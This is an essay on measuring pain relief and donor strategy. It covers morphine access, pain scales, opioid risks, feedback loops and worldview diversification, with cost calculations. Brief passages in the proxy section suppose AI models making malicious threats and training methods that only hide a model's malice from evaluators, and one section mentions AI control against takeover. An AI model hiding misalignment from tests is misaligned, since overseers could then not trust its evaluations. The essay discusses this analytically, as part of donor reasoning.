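Most cancer patients can rate their pain with a number, and can give a lower one an hour after a dose of morphine, whereas researchers have to judge for themselves how much a broken keel bone hurts a hen. Measuring how much suffering was relieved is therefore easier for morphine than for animal reforms, where the evidence on this step is weakest. Other steps are harder to track for morphine than for hens. Governments know roughly how much morphine they import, but few know how many patients it reached, and the drug can harm people who were never in pain.

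### Counting the people who need relief

*Alleviating the access abyss in palliative care and pain relief* (Knaul, Farmer and colleagues, 2017), the report of a Lancet Commission, a panel of experts convened by the medical journal, introduced a measure called serious health-related suffering. Suffering counts as serious if it impairs a person's physical, social or emotional functioning and only medical help can relieve it. For 20 conditions, including cancer, HIV and dementia, the panel estimated what share of patients have each of 15 symptoms and for how long. It then applied those estimates to death statistics.

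The Lancet Commission on Palliative Care and Pain Relief estimated in 2017 that 25.5 million of the 56.2 million people who died in 2015 had experienced serious health-related suffering, along with 35.5 million people who survived the year. More than 80 per cent of these people lived in low- and middle-income countries. Their suffering that year totalled about 6 billion days if all of a patient's symptoms fell on the same days, and 21 billion if none of them did.

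These figures rest heavily on expert opinion, because hardly anyone had collected data on how long patients suffer. Knaul and colleagues aimed only to be right within a factor of ten, and did not try to rank symptoms by intensity. The measure also can't show whether care is working, because it counts suffering that needs treatment whether or not the patient gets any. Giving morphine to every dying patient in Haiti would not change the country's figure. The measure varies between populations only with who dies of what, and by this count half of all deaths in rich countries involve serious suffering, compared with 39 per cent in the poorest.

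*The evolution of serious health-related suffering from 1990 to 2021*, by Knaul, Arreola-Ornelas and colleagues, gives the newest global estimate of such suffering, almost 73.5 million people in 2021, 80 per cent of them in low- and middle-income countries. That total can't be compared directly with the earlier estimate of 61 million, because they revised the method in between. With the revised method, the total grew by 74 per cent from 1990 to 2021, and population growth explains only half of that increase. Estimates for children vary more. *Palliative Care for Children*, from the international children's palliative care network ICPCN, gives a new estimate of 10.6 million people under 20 in 2023, while earlier estimates ranged from 1.2 million to 21 million.

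### Where the morphine goes

Opioid drugs such as morphine are easier to measure than suffering because governments report trade in them to the United Nations. The table gives some of the 2017 report's figures, averaged over 2010 to 2013.

| Place | Opioids per patient needing palliative care, in mg of morphine a year | Share of need met |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 55,704 | 3,150% |
| Western Europe | 18,316 | 870% |
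| Mexico | 562 | 36% |
| Uganda | 53 | 11% |
| India | 43 | 4% |
| Haiti | 5.3 | 0.8% |
| Nigeria | 0.8 | 0.2% |

Low-income countries received 0.1 of the 298.5 tonnes of morphine-equivalent opioids distributed worldwide each year. Knaul and colleagues put the shortfall at about 48.5 tonnes a year. Supplying that amount would cost $145 million at the lowest retail prices that some rich countries pay, and about four times as much at the prices each region reported.

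The gap has narrowed since then. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Availability of pharmaceutical opioids for medical use by region* reports that supply per person rose by 263 per cent in low- and middle-income countries between 2015 and 2024 and fell by 15 per cent in rich ones. In 2024 the poorer group had less than 6 per cent as much per person as the richer one. Those figures imply that it had at most about 1.4 per cent as much in 2015.

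A donor who looked only at the fast growth in total medical opioid use could overestimate progress against pain. UNODC's *Availability of controlled pharmaceutical opioids for medical use* shows that drugs used only as painkillers, for moderate to severe pain, made up 29 per cent of medical opioid use in 2024, and that their availability had fallen by a third since 2012. Another 34 per cent consisted of preparations often used in cough syrup.

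The world also has enough raw material. The International Narcotics Control Board, which oversees the drug treaties, thinks some governments underestimate what their patients need and that emergencies block supplies in other countries (INCB 2026). Supply can also depend on a single firm. South African pharmacies got no morphine powder from November 2025 to early January because the country's only bulk importer could not obtain it, according to Business Day's *Barrs Pharmaceuticals restores morphine powder supplies* (2026). Pharmacists use the powder to make the syrup that public patients rely on. Doctors noticed the shortage at once and said that many patients were in uncontrolled pain, but nobody could say how many patients were affected or for how many days.

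### What a number from 0 to 10 can show

Clinicians usually measure pain by asking patients to rate it from 0, meaning no pain, to 10, meaning the worst pain imaginable, before and after treatment. Researchers often treat a fall of about two points, or 30 per cent, as large enough to matter to the patient. They also count the hours or days a patient spends above a threshold for severe pain, often 7.

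A fall in reported pain after treatment doesn't prove that the treatment caused it. People seek help when their pain is at its worst, so many would report less pain a week later even without treatment, and some improve because they expect to. Trials therefore assign patients at random to the treatment or to a comparison, such as a placebo or their usual care. Few doctors would give a placebo to someone with severe cancer pain, so trials of morphine for such pain usually compare it with another drug.

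In one such trial, published in 2016, Elena Bandieri and colleagues assigned 240 cancer patients with moderate pain to low-dose morphine or a weaker opioid for 28 days. Pain fell by at least a fifth in 88 per cent of the morphine group and 58 per cent of the weaker-opioid group, so about one patient in three benefited from getting morphine instead of the weaker drug. The patients knew which drug they were taking, which could have influenced their answers, but that alone is unlikely to explain a difference of 30 percentage points.

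The pain scale works best for comparing one person's pain at different times. One patient's 6 may be another's 8, because the worst pain someone can imagine depends on what they have been through. Averaging over a large random sample removes much of this problem within a trial. But it doesn't help a funder compare a cancer ward in Kampala with a headache clinic in London, because the two groups of patients may use the numbers differently.

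Infants and people with advanced dementia can't rate their own pain, so nurses score their faces, movements and crying. This is closer to how pain is judged in the hens, and the score doesn't help the patient if staff don't act on it. allAfrica's *Children Are Dying in Pain Because Our Palliative Care Is So Poor* describes a one-month-old South African baby for whom a paediatrician had prescribed low-dose morphine. The local hospital had none. A social worker arranged to get some from 300 kilometres away, but the ward sister did not want to give it, the medical manager agreed with her, and the baby died screaming.

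Pain scores can also show where opioid shipping figures mislead. *Impact of opioid-free analgesia on pain severity and patient satisfaction after discharge* followed surgical patients in 25 countries. After adjustment for differences between patients, the 1,923 in high-income countries had nine times the odds of going home with opioids compared with the rest. Yet the median patient in each group spent 10 per cent of the first week, or about 17 hours, in severe pain. This was not a randomised trial, and recovering from surgery is unlike dying of cancer, but the result suggests that milligrams per patient are a poor guide to relief once people are being sent home with drugs they may not need.

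### Uganda and Kerala

The evidence for national programmes is much weaker than the evidence for morphine. Uganda has too few doctors, so it lets specially trained nurses prescribe morphine. Its 53 mg per patient is tiny by rich countries' standards but more than 60 times Nigeria's. However, the policy was not randomly assigned, and some international support for palliative care went to Uganda and a few other English-speaking countries for historical reasons, so money may explain part of the difference.

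In the Indian state of Kerala, community volunteers and clinics care for people at home. The doctor M. R. Rajagopal recalls a man with lung cancer who arrived in agony, took morphine, and within a couple of hours could hardly believe the change. When he returned a month later, the clinic had run out of morphine. Rajagopal says such shortages have ended in Kerala, but not in most of India. Knaul and colleagues cite Kerala, Uganda and Costa Rica as places that safely widened access to pain relief, but say that nobody has formally evaluated any of the three.

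Chile has run a pain programme for cancer patients since 1995 and gave them a legal right to broader palliative care in 2004. *Past trends and future projections of palliative care needs in Chile* attributes greater access to opioids partly to these schemes, but access doesn't show how much pain the law prevented. To measure that, someone would have needed to ask patients about their pain before and after the law took effect, or in regions that adopted it at different times.

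### The cost of a day

Figures from Knaul and colleagues allow a rough estimate of what it costs to prevent a day of severe pain in low- and middle-income countries, although the researchers did not calculate this themselves.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Days with any symptom | The experts' figure, counting each symptom separately | 16.9 billion a year |
| Days in pain | Pain accounts for 20% of these (they say "more than 20%") | 3.4 billion |
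| Days in moderate to severe pain | Mild pain is three times as common | 845 million |
| Days relieved | Morphine reduces the pain to mild on three days in four | 634 million |
| Cost of the missing morphine | 99% of $145 million, at the lowest prices | $144 million |

That comes to about 23 cents a day, or closer to 90 cents at the prices countries reported paying. The missing 48 tonnes would provide 57 mg for each of the 845 million days, which is an ordinary dose for cancer pain, so the figures are at least consistent. But I assumed the share of days relieved, and some of those patients already have morphine, which would make each remaining day somewhat more expensive. "Moderate to severe" also includes pain that isn't severe.

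Knaul and colleagues also priced a basic package of medicines, equipment and staff, at $2.16 per person per year in low-income countries and $0.78 in lower-middle-income ones. Spread evenly over the roughly 6.2 billion people in poorer countries, the 845 million days come to 0.137 per person. If the package only relieved pain, and did so on three days in four, a day of relief would cost about $21 in the poorest countries and $7.60 in the next group. These figures are too high because the package also treats breathlessness, nausea and depression, but they also leave out the extra cost of training staff and securing supply chains.

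The hospice in the earlier examples relieved 5,000 days of pain, which would cost between $38,000 and $105,000 at the package prices. Cost estimates vary widely, from 23 cents to $21 per day of relief. But a donor who is wrong about the cost by a factor of ten can still be confident that the direct effect is good, and so is in a much easier position than one who doesn't know whether a research grant helps.

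### Cluster headache

Cluster headache causes attacks of extreme pain around one eye that last from 15 minutes to three hours and can strike several times a day. About one person in 1,000 has it at some point. In a survey published in 2021 by the neurologist Mark Burish and colleagues, 1,604 patients rated the attacks 9.7 out of 10 on average. Those who had given birth rated labour 7.2. Because the same people rated both pains, differences in how people use the scale matter less.

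Breathing pure oxygen can stop an attack of cluster headache. In 2009 Anna Cohen and colleagues in London published a trial in which patients treated some attacks with oxygen and others with ordinary air, without knowing which was which. Patients were free of pain within 15 minutes in 78 per cent of attacks treated with oxygen and 20 per cent of those treated with air. The design was clean and the effect was large, but only 76 patients provided usable data. There is even less evidence on prevention for some of the treatments that patients are keenest on. A placebo-controlled trial of psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, reported results for 14 people in 2022. The psilocybin group had about three fewer attacks a week than before, but chance could easily explain the difference.

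Suppose a patient has 400 attacks a year that would each last an hour, and that oxygen ends an extra 58 per cent of them at 15 minutes. Oxygen would then prevent 174 hours of pain a year. If a year's supply cost $1,000, each hour prevented would cost about $5.75. The hospice package costs $7.60 for a 24-hour day of moderate to severe pain, or 32 cents an hour. On these numbers, oxygen is the better use of money only if an hour of cluster headache is at least 18 times as bad as an hour of the pain hospices mostly treat.

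The 0 to 10 scale doesn't show how much worse a 10 is than a 5. Many patients would find it absurd to call a 10 twice as bad, as a linear scale would imply, and some advocates think each step near the top is several times worse than the one below. If each point doubled the badness, a 10 would be 32 times as bad as a 5, and the comparison would favor the oxygen. If each point multiplied it by 1.5, a 10 would be about 8 times as bad, and the comparison would favor the hospice. The same uncertainty affects the pain categories that researchers use for hens, though with people, researchers can at least ask someone who has had both pains.

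### Dependence, diversion and overdose

Opioids can cause dependence, and an overdose stops a person's breathing. The World Health Organization attributes about 450,000 deaths a year to opioids, according to Business Standard's *WHO revises opioid treatment guidelines to prevent overdose deaths*, and fewer than one in ten people who need treatment for dependence get it. A programme that relieved dying patients' pain but let morphine reach the illegal market could do more harm than good.

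The main warning comes from the United States, where prescription opioid sales nearly quadrupled between 1999 and 2014, after a manufacturer had marketed a slow-release opioid intensively for chronic pain. The rate of opioid overdose deaths more than doubled between 2000 and 2015. Knaul and colleagues blame the epidemic on marketing and on the heavy use of opioids for pain that other treatments suit better. Their table gives this some support. Western Europe had almost nine times the opioids its palliative patients needed and no epidemic on the American scale, so a generous supply doesn't produce one by itself.

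Restricting prescriptions later did not undo the damage quickly. *Declining but Pronounced State-Level Disparities in Prescription Opioid Distribution* reports that distribution in the United States began to fall in 2011. Deaths were still rising in 2016, by then largely from illicit drugs such as heroin and fentanyl. This is evidence that regulation matters most before people become dependent.

In poorer countries, opioid misuse seems to have a different source. Kamran Niaz, an epidemiologist at the UN drugs office, wrote that West Africa's problem is mostly tramadol, which traffickers bring in as tablets of about 250 mg when the approved maximum is 100 mg (Niaz (2026), in *Opioid drugs (56) Drivers of opioid use disorders in LMICs*). A hospice's morphine syrup is a different product and reaches patients by a different route. But Niaz also blames badly regulated health care, and a morphine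 programme would have to work within the same system.

The precautions are simple: locked cupboards, a record of every dose, and an authority to investigate clinics that prescribe unusually large or small amounts. Knaul and colleagues report a low risk of dependence among palliative patients and no evidence that careful expansion would increase misuse. But their evidence came from few places, and none of their three model programmes has had a formal evaluation. Precautions also leave some pain untreated. Both fear of morphine and a lack of supply kept it from the baby in South Africa.

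A rough calculation shows how much leakage would cancel the benefit. Suppose a programme treats 1,000 dying patients for 90 days each and relieves severe pain on three days in four, or 67,500 days in total. If each case of dependence it caused lasted five years, and each of those days were as bad as a day of severe pain, the programme would do net harm at 37 cases per 1,000 patients. If a donor also counted each day of life lost to overdose as equal to a day of severe pain, five deaths at 40 years each would outweigh the relief. Those rates would be high for a supervised programme giving oral morphine to dying patients. They are less reassuring for a programme that expands to treat long-term back pain, because many more people would take the drug for much longer.

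*Opioid use in Latin America* objects to other researchers' description of an "alarming expansion" in opioid prescribing in the region. It argues that they looked mainly at chronic pain unrelated to cancer and overlooked surgery, injuries and dying patients. National totals can't settle this dispute because they don't show what the drugs were for.

### Longer lives, richer families and animals

Someone whose life is saved, or whose family is better off, will probably eat more meat, eggs and fish. If farmed animals suffer badly, a charity that helps people could increase total suffering when animals are counted. This is often called the meat-eater problem, and it applies to most aid.

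About 70 billion land animals are killed for meat each year, or about 9 per person. The average is far lower in poor countries, though meat consumption there tends to rise quickly with income. When a charity saves a young child's life, even a few animals eaten each year add up over the decades the child may live.

Palliative care raises less concern about people living longer and eating more animals, because it rarely extends life by much. The strongest evidence that it sometimes does is an American trial from 2010, in which Jennifer Temel and colleagues randomly assigned 151 patients with advanced lung cancer to standard treatment, either alone or with early palliative care. Those who received palliative care had a better quality of life and a median survival of 11.6 months, compared with 8.9 months for the others. Later trials have mostly not found a gain of that size. Even if the gain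 were real, 2.7 more months of eating at the world average would mean two more animals eaten per patient, and very ill people eat little. Health funders have neglected palliative care partly because their usual measures reward longer lives, but for a donor worried about animals, its small effect on lifespan is an advantage.

The effect through money could be larger. Relatives often leave work to look after the dying, and Knaul and colleagues expect public provision of care to protect families from ruinous medical bills. Suppose it leaves a family $300 better off, and they spend a tenth of that on chicken at $3 a kilogram. They would buy 10 kg, or about six birds. The Better Chicken Commitment would spare each bird an estimated 33 hours of disabling pain, so a conventionally raised bird must endure at least that much. For six birds, that is about 200 hours, or eight days, compared with 67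 days of relief for the patient.

The offset is then 12 per cent if a chicken's hour counts as much as a person's, and smaller if it counts for less. But $30 could buy several hundred small farmed shrimp, and the result would then depend on how much a shrimp suffers, as it did for the cage-free reforms. The offset is also harder to find in data than a switch from eggs to shrimp, because economists would have to follow the diets of bereaved families for years, with a comparison group that had no hospice.

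Effects beyond that, on population, politics or the chance of a catastrophe, are a matter of complex cluelessness here as everywhere else.

### What anyone actually monitors

| Link | What somebody records | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Opioids reach the country | Yearly reports to the UN drug bodies | What the drugs were for |
| Clinics can offer care | Indicators of services, training and medicines | Whether patients are in less pain |
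| The patient feels better | Pain scores in a well-run hospice, and trials | Scores for whole districts or countries |
| Drugs harm other people | Death records and drug seizures, mainly in richer countries | Whether the drugs came from a clinic |
| Families eat more animal products | National food statistics | Any connection with palliative care |

Official monitoring has grown in the area covered by the second row. allAfrica's *Le manque de soins palliatifs en région francophone n'est pas une fatalité* describes a comparison of 22 French-speaking African countries on 14 World Health Organization indicators. Three in four were at the lowest stage of palliative care development, and 77 per cent had no specialist palliative service for children. Such indicators show where patients are unlikely to get help, but a country could improve on all of them without getting its morphine from a warehouse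 in the capital to patients.

The effect of treatment on the suffering of people who can speak is much easier to observe than the effect of reforms on the suffering of animals. Trials can test it, patients can correct a nurse's assessment, and nobody has to guess their distress from their behaviour. The number of individuals helped is better known for hens, because cage-free flocks are counted, while nobody keeps a similar count of patients whose pain a programme has brought under control. Side effects on third parties are hard to trace in both cases, though overdose deaths, unlike shrimp deaths, are recorded on death certificates.

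Collecting the missing figures would not be expensive, because hospice nurses already write down pain scores. A hospice network could publish each month how many patients it saw, how many reported a score of 7 or more, and on how many days morphine ran out.

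## Feedback loops and diversified giving as protection against backfire

If a hospice published its pain scores every month, donors could notice trouble and respond. Donors to research on suffering risks have no feedback this direct. They can look for earlier signs that the work is going wrong, or they can spread their money so that one mistake does less damage.

In a feedback loop, people act, find out what happened and adjust what they do next. This prevents harm only if the feedback reflects what people care about, arrives while they can still change course, and reaches someone with the power to stop.

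Suppose a ten-year campaign has a 70 per cent chance of doing 1 unit of good every year and a 30 per cent chance of doing 1 unit of harm every year. A donor who pays for all ten years expects 4 units of good. If the first year's results reliably show whether the campaign does good or harm, the donor can stop a harmful one, and the expected good rises to 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 1, or 6.7. If the results arrive only after ten years, the expected good stays at 4. If the first year's results are unrelated to the real effect and lead the donor to stop half the time, the expected good falls to 2.2, which is worse than ignoring them, because the donor is as likely to stop a good campaign as a harmful one.

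Work on lead poisoning is an example of a good feedback loop. After a 2019 study found high levels of lead in Bangladeshi turmeric, the country's food regulator stepped in. Later tests showed about 30 per cent less lead in people's blood, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), a large American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Blood levels can take years to respond to a new policy, so the funder also tracks lead in spices and paint. For a goal such as making a bioterrorist catastrophe less likely, it finds formal calculations less helpful and relies more on intermediate goals and judgement.

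Charity often lacks a way to stop work that is failing. Coefficient Giving points out that a company that makes no profit eventually runs out of money, while no similar mechanism moves donations towards whatever works best. A charity that does harm can keep raising money as long as donors like its reports. A donor can partly make up for this by giving in yearly instalments and agreeing in advance which results would end the grant.

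### What donors can learn, and how soon

| Signal | When it arrives | What it shows | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' pain scores | Minutes to days | How much pain patients report | The nurse, at once |
| Hen counts and X-rays | Months to years | Housing and injuries, but not feelings | Campaigners, though farmers may already have rebuilt their barns |
| Tests on AI models | Hours to weeks | How a current model behaves in that test | The researchers, before they publish |
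| Adoption by AI companies | Months to years | That companies find the work useful | Mainly the companies |
| Expert review | Weeks to months | Whether the reviewers can find a flaw | The researchers or their funder |

Suffering-risk researchers can get feedback fastest by testing AI models, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's planned evaluations of bargaining would add to these tests. A donor learns more from a bad result than a good one, because a method that passes could still fail with more capable systems or in a way that nobody tested.

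Adoption by companies is easy to mistake for success. By the end of 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk wanted a reputation as a leader in one area of research relevant to suffering risks, and it planned "externally legible" experiments on language models. That is a sensible plan for a charity that needs companies to use its ideas. But if a method does 1 unit of good or harm in one company's models, it could do 5 units of the same in five companies' models. A donor can use adoption to judge how large the effect might be, but not whether it is good or harmful. Adoption also makes the work harder to stop, since the charity can't withdraw a technique that companies already use.

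The same difficulty affects much larger funders. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student-run summer programme that trained people for careers in AI safety. The first cohort had five fellows. The programme, now called MATS, takes around 100 scholars in each cohort and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This is good evidence that the grant helped to build a field, but the figure would be just as high if those alumni were helping companies to release dangerous models sooner. Coefficient Giving's list of achievements counts the lives its health grants have saved and the animals whose conditions have improved, but for AI it names the researchers and organisations it has supported.

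Expert review can catch a flaw in a proposal before anyone uses it. It works best where reviewers can check the reasoning, as when DiGiovanni noticed that a published bargaining algorithm could encourage exploitation. Strategic readiness research at the Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) is partly an internal review of this kind.

A funder could estimate how many risks reviewers have missed with a method that ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose two reviewers separately look for ways a proposal might backfire. One finds 8 and the other finds 6, and 4 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of what the first one found, which suggests that she finds about half of everything, so the total would be about 12. Together they have found 10, so perhaps 2 remain. The estimate assumes that the reviewers think independently. Colleagues from the same small field tend to find and miss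 the same things, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. The estimate would be more reliable if one reviewer came from a different field.

Feedback on present relief is much better than feedback on work on AI suffering risks, but it covers only direct effects. Death records from barns and pain scores from a ward would not show that shoppers had switched from eggs to shrimp, or that another donor had moved money to a worse project. Choosing relief for its feedback therefore protects a donor against bad delivery but offers little protection against backfire through wider effects.

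### How a proxy can improve while the aim gets worse

When people can't observe what they care about, they measure something related to it, called a proxy. The proxy and the aim can move in opposite directions, as when a company raises the fulfilment rate for cage-free pledges by deleting a pledge it has broken.

In other cases people respond to the proxy in a way that undoes the benefit. Suppose a test shows that an AI system makes malicious threats in 2 per cent of negotiations, and a new training method cuts the rate to 0.2 per cent. A company that had been using the system for 1,000 negotiations was causing 20 threats. Reassured by the test, it now uses the system for 20,000 negotiations, and the number of threats doubles to 40 despite the lower rate.

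When researchers select methods by a proxy, the proxy can stop tracking their aim even if nobody behaves differently afterwards. Suppose they try 100 ways of making a model less malicious. Ten remove the malice, 30 only hide it from the usual questions, and 60 do nothing. If the researchers keep every method that passes the usual questions, they keep 40, and three-quarters of those only hide the malice. Dubiński and colleagues found that actual attempts to fix misalignment can hide it in this way.

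The usual remedy is to keep a second measure that nobody has used to choose or improve the method. For example, an outside evaluator could hold a private set of cues and test a model on them only after the company had declared it fixed. Lead campaigners have a better remedy because they can wait for blood tests. Suffering-risk researchers can find better proxies, but they will never have an equivalent test.

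### Worldview diversification

Some philanthropists spread their giving across causes, much as investors who can't tell which company will fail buy shares in several. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016), written when Karnofsky was leading Open Philanthropy, gives the best-known argument for this. He uses "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. Worldview diversification means putting substantial resources, though not necessarily equal amounts, behind each worldview that a funder finds highly plausible.

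Karnofsky begins with the case against diversifying. GiveWell estimated at the time that $100 spent on malaria nets saved about one year of human life. His organisation estimated that campaigns spared over 200 hens from cages for each dollar, which he roughly valued at one year of hen life for every cent spent. If a hen's year matters as much as a person's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar, and if hens don't matter, they do none. It would be a coincidence if the true ratio made the two causes about equally good. A funder who wants to do the most good on average might therefore give everything to the cause it thinks is best.

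His reply depends partly on diminishing returns. He guesses that, beyond some tens of millions of dollars a year, giving a cause such as AI risk or farm animal welfare ten times as much money would achieve only about twice as much. For example, if one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others, a tenth of the budget might do 5 units of good under the best worldview and 1 under each of the others. Spending the whole budget on the best one would then do 10 units, while splitting it evenly would do 5 + 9, or 14.

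Karnofsky accepts that this argument for spreading a budget across worldviews fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude. If the best worldview were 1,000 times as good as each of the others, concentrating the budget on it would do 2,000 units of good, while spreading the budget would do 1,009. Many supporters of suffering-risk work make claims of that size, so a funder who accepted their figures couldn't use this argument to justify giving to hospices as well.

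Moral uncertainty is another reason to diversify. One view is that a hen's suffering matters as much as a person's, and another is that it hardly matters at all. There may be no common scale on which to average the two. Alexander Berger, who now runs Coefficient Giving, has said that multiplying probabilities by such values is a "chaotic process" that tends to produce either total commitment to chickens or none, and he trusts neither result.

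The third argument is about fairness. Karnofsky imagines people with incompatible values who must agree on how to use money before any of them knows who will be rich. They might agree that a very rich member should fund everyone's favourite cause up to the point of diminishing returns. By his rough figures, the rich member would achieve half as much by their own standards as they would by funding only their own cause, while the others would achieve far more by theirs than if their causes got nothing.

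Coefficient Giving, which directed over $1 billion in 2025, still diversifies its giving. Its *Worldview Diversification* describes four worldviews, which emphasise measurable gains in human wellbeing, catastrophic risks, scientific progress, and animals. The organisation generally sets each worldview's share of funding by how credible it finds that worldview, without a precise formula, and accepts that it will fail to maximise impact by any single standard. It also spreads its AI funding and looks for work that seems good across many possible futures. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists Coefficient Giving among its funders, so the organisation supports both suffering-risk research and hen welfare campaigns.

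### What the arguments assume about harm

These arguments were not designed for a donor who fears doing harm. Karnofsky says a philanthropist can risk being wrong because failing to do any good has no special consequences, unlike bankruptcy for an investor. When he allows for mistaken estimates, his worst case is a worldview whose projects turn out to be worth nothing, which is still better than a project that backfires.

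In the example with ten worldviews, suppose one of the nine ordinary ones does harm instead of good. The total from spreading the money is then 13 units minus the harm, so spreading beats concentrating only if the harm is below 3 units. If nobody knows how much harm it might do, we can't tell from diminishing returns alone whether spreading is better.

The agreement between people with different values is also harder to reach. Someone who thinks that publishing research on threats makes threats more likely would gain nothing from a promise to fund everyone's favourite cause if it included that research. They might accept only projects that nobody in the group expected to do harm, which would favour narrow corrections to AI models over broad advocacy.

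*Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines which goals would justify a funder in splitting money between two causes. It leaves out diminishing returns, so the causes differ only in how much good a dollar does. A funder who maximises expected value should then give everything to the cause expected to do the most good per dollar. Regret is the gap between what the money achieved and what the best choice would have achieved, and a funder who wants to keep the largest possible regret small should split the money. If neither cause can do harm, the shares should be proportional to the most good that each might do. The essay describes these upper limits as guesswork.

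The method can be extended to a cause that might do harm, but the result isn't cautious. Suppose suffering-risk research is worth anything from −5 to +6 per unit of money, and present relief anything from +1 to +2. Giving everything to relief risks missing up to 5 units (6 − 1), while giving everything to research risks being up to 7 units worse off (2 + 5). The split that minimizes the largest regret gives 5/12 of the money, or about 42 per cent, to research. In the worst case, that split does 1.5 units of net harm per unit of money.

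### Whether a mix can settle the sign

A donor with the same figures could instead ask how much research the relief can pay for. Let *s* be the share that goes to research. In the worst case research is worth −5 and relief +1, so the mix is worth

−5*s* + (1 − *s*) = 1 − 6*s*

This is positive only if *s* is less than one sixth, so a donor who gives less than that share to research does net good under every estimate.

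| Share to research | Value of the mix | Mix compared with giving everything to relief |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +1 to +2 | 0 |
| 10% | +0.4 to +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.5 |
| 16.7% | 0 to +2.7 | −1.2 to +0.8 |
| 25% | −0.5 to +3.0 | −1.8 to +1.3 |
| 42% | −1.5 to +3.7 | −2.9 to +2.1 |
| 100% | −5 to +6 | −7 to +5 |

The last column shows the limits of the result. Each unit of money moved from relief to research changes the total by between −5 − 2 = −7 and 6 − 1 = +5. Giving 10 per cent to research therefore makes the total between 0.7 units lower and 0.5 units higher than giving everything to relief. The mix is better than pure relief under some estimates and worse under others, so Mogensen's maximality rule doesn't rank the two. It permits the 10 per cent mix without favouring it, and also permits the 42 per cent mix and pure research.

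Staying under one sixth matters only to a donor who adds a second rule, that a gift must be better than doing nothing under every estimate. Giving everything to relief already meets that rule, and the figures provide no reason for a donor who has decided to give to compare the gift with giving nothing.

The share of one sixth also depends on the two ranges being of similar size. In the earlier example, the research grant might cause a million days of severe pain, while the hospice prevents 5,000 for the same money. Relief then offsets the worst case only if research gets less than about 0.5 per cent of the money, or $50 out of every $10,000. The range for relief also leaves out its effects on the far future. If those effects made relief worth anything from −3 to +5, the worst case for the mix would be negative whatever share research got. When uncertain effects vary independently and a donor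 can add them all up, a mix can be positive under every estimate only if at least one of the options in it already is.

Also donating to measurable relief only reduces the share of giving that goes to AI suffering research. Unlike fire insurance, which pays out when the building burns, a hospice doesn't relieve more pain when a research project goes wrong.

### Pairing projects whose risks cancel

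A true hedge does more good in exactly those cases where the other project does harm. Thornley's projects A and B hedge each other in this way. A donor who splits the money equally between them, instead of tossing a coin to choose one, is certain to do 4 units of good under either estimate, provided that returns don't diminish.

Advocacy for digital minds could have a partner of this kind. In the earlier example, advocacy moved 1 percentage point of probability from exploitation (100 units of suffering) to protection (10 units), but also moved half a percentage point from protection to an AI takeover. A project on AI control might move that half point back from takeover to protection. The table shows how much expected suffering each prevents, depending on how much a takeover would cause.

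| Project | Takeover causes 0 units | Takeover causes 50 units | Takeover causes 300 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy alone | 0.95 | 0.70 | −0.55 |
| AI control alone | −0.05 | 0.20 | 1.45 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Each project alone does harm under one of the estimates, but together the projects do the same amount of good under every estimate because they leave the chance of a takeover unchanged. The donor therefore doesn't need to know how bad a takeover would be, which is one of the hardest questions in the field.

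The donor still needs to know how AI control affects the chance of a takeover. If it makes companies complacent and raises the chance by half a percentage point, the pair causes 2 units of suffering when a takeover would cause 300. Pairing can therefore make up for a lack of outcome robustness if the donor has implementation robustness. It also deals only with risks that someone has already thought of, because a donor can't choose a partner project to offset a danger that nobody has noticed.

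Animal campaigners can test paired campaigns more easily. A reform that raises the price of chicken might lead people to eat more fish, and one that raises the price of fish might lead them to eat more chicken. If both reforms go ahead, shoppers have less reason to switch. The two campaigns could even take place in different countries, as long as a rise in fish eaten in one is offset by a fall in the other, which researchers could check using shopping records.

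Larger portfolios can offset side effects on several groups at once. For example, a hypothetical donor gives $1 to a health programme for every $4 to a project for farmed animals and $5 to a project for wild animals.

| Project | Effect on people | Effect on farmed animals | Effect on wild animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, per part | 100 to 200 | −300 to 50 | −50 to 50 |
| Farmed animals, per part | −10 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 | −100 to 100 |
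| Wild animals, per part | −10 to 10 | −10 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 |
| All ten parts together | 10 to 290 | 50 to 4,100 | 50 to 5,450 |

Only the portfolio is sure to help all three groups. It is useful to a donor who has no idea how to compare a person's suffering with an animal's. A donor who counts every unit in the table equally doesn't need it, because the wild-animal project alone is worth at least 100 − 10 − 10 = 80 per part. Portfolios of this kind help when a donor is unsure how to compare beneficiaries, but not when the donor doubts whether any of the projects works, since every project in the table is certain to help at least one group.

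### How other donors respond

Other donors' reactions can change the effect of a carefully chosen mix of gifts. Suppose someone gives $900 to a hospice and $100 to research, which is below the one-sixth limit. Another donor who had planned to give the hospice $300 sees that it has enough and sends the money to research instead. The net effect of the first donor's gifts is $600 more for relief and $400 more for research. With the ranges used above, the worst case is now a net harm. The limit is easy to cross because, with this split, the guarantee fails if each dollar given to relief leads other donors to move more than about 7 cents from relief to research.

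Displacement can also work in the other direction. The Center on Long-Term Risk gets part of its income from institutions, so a private gift to it might lead one of them to give less and spend the difference on welfare reforms for hens. The gift's net effect would then be to fund those reforms rather than research. A donor could ask a charity's main funders what they would do if the charity raised more elsewhere, though the funders may not know.

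Funding can change quickly. In the largest recent shift, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced in July 2026 that a $175 million commitment had grown almost sixfold, which it called a one-off surge. GiveWell recommends health charities, and both organisations have since lowered their funding thresholds, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*. A small gift to GiveWell's fund may therefore pay for a somewhat less effective project than before. GiveWell (2026) says that needs still far exceed the money it expects to raise. If so, other donors' gifts to the charities it recommends should mostly add to the total and not push the large funder's money elsewhere. But a further gift to a small research charity that has met its fundraising target is more likely to replace someone else's.

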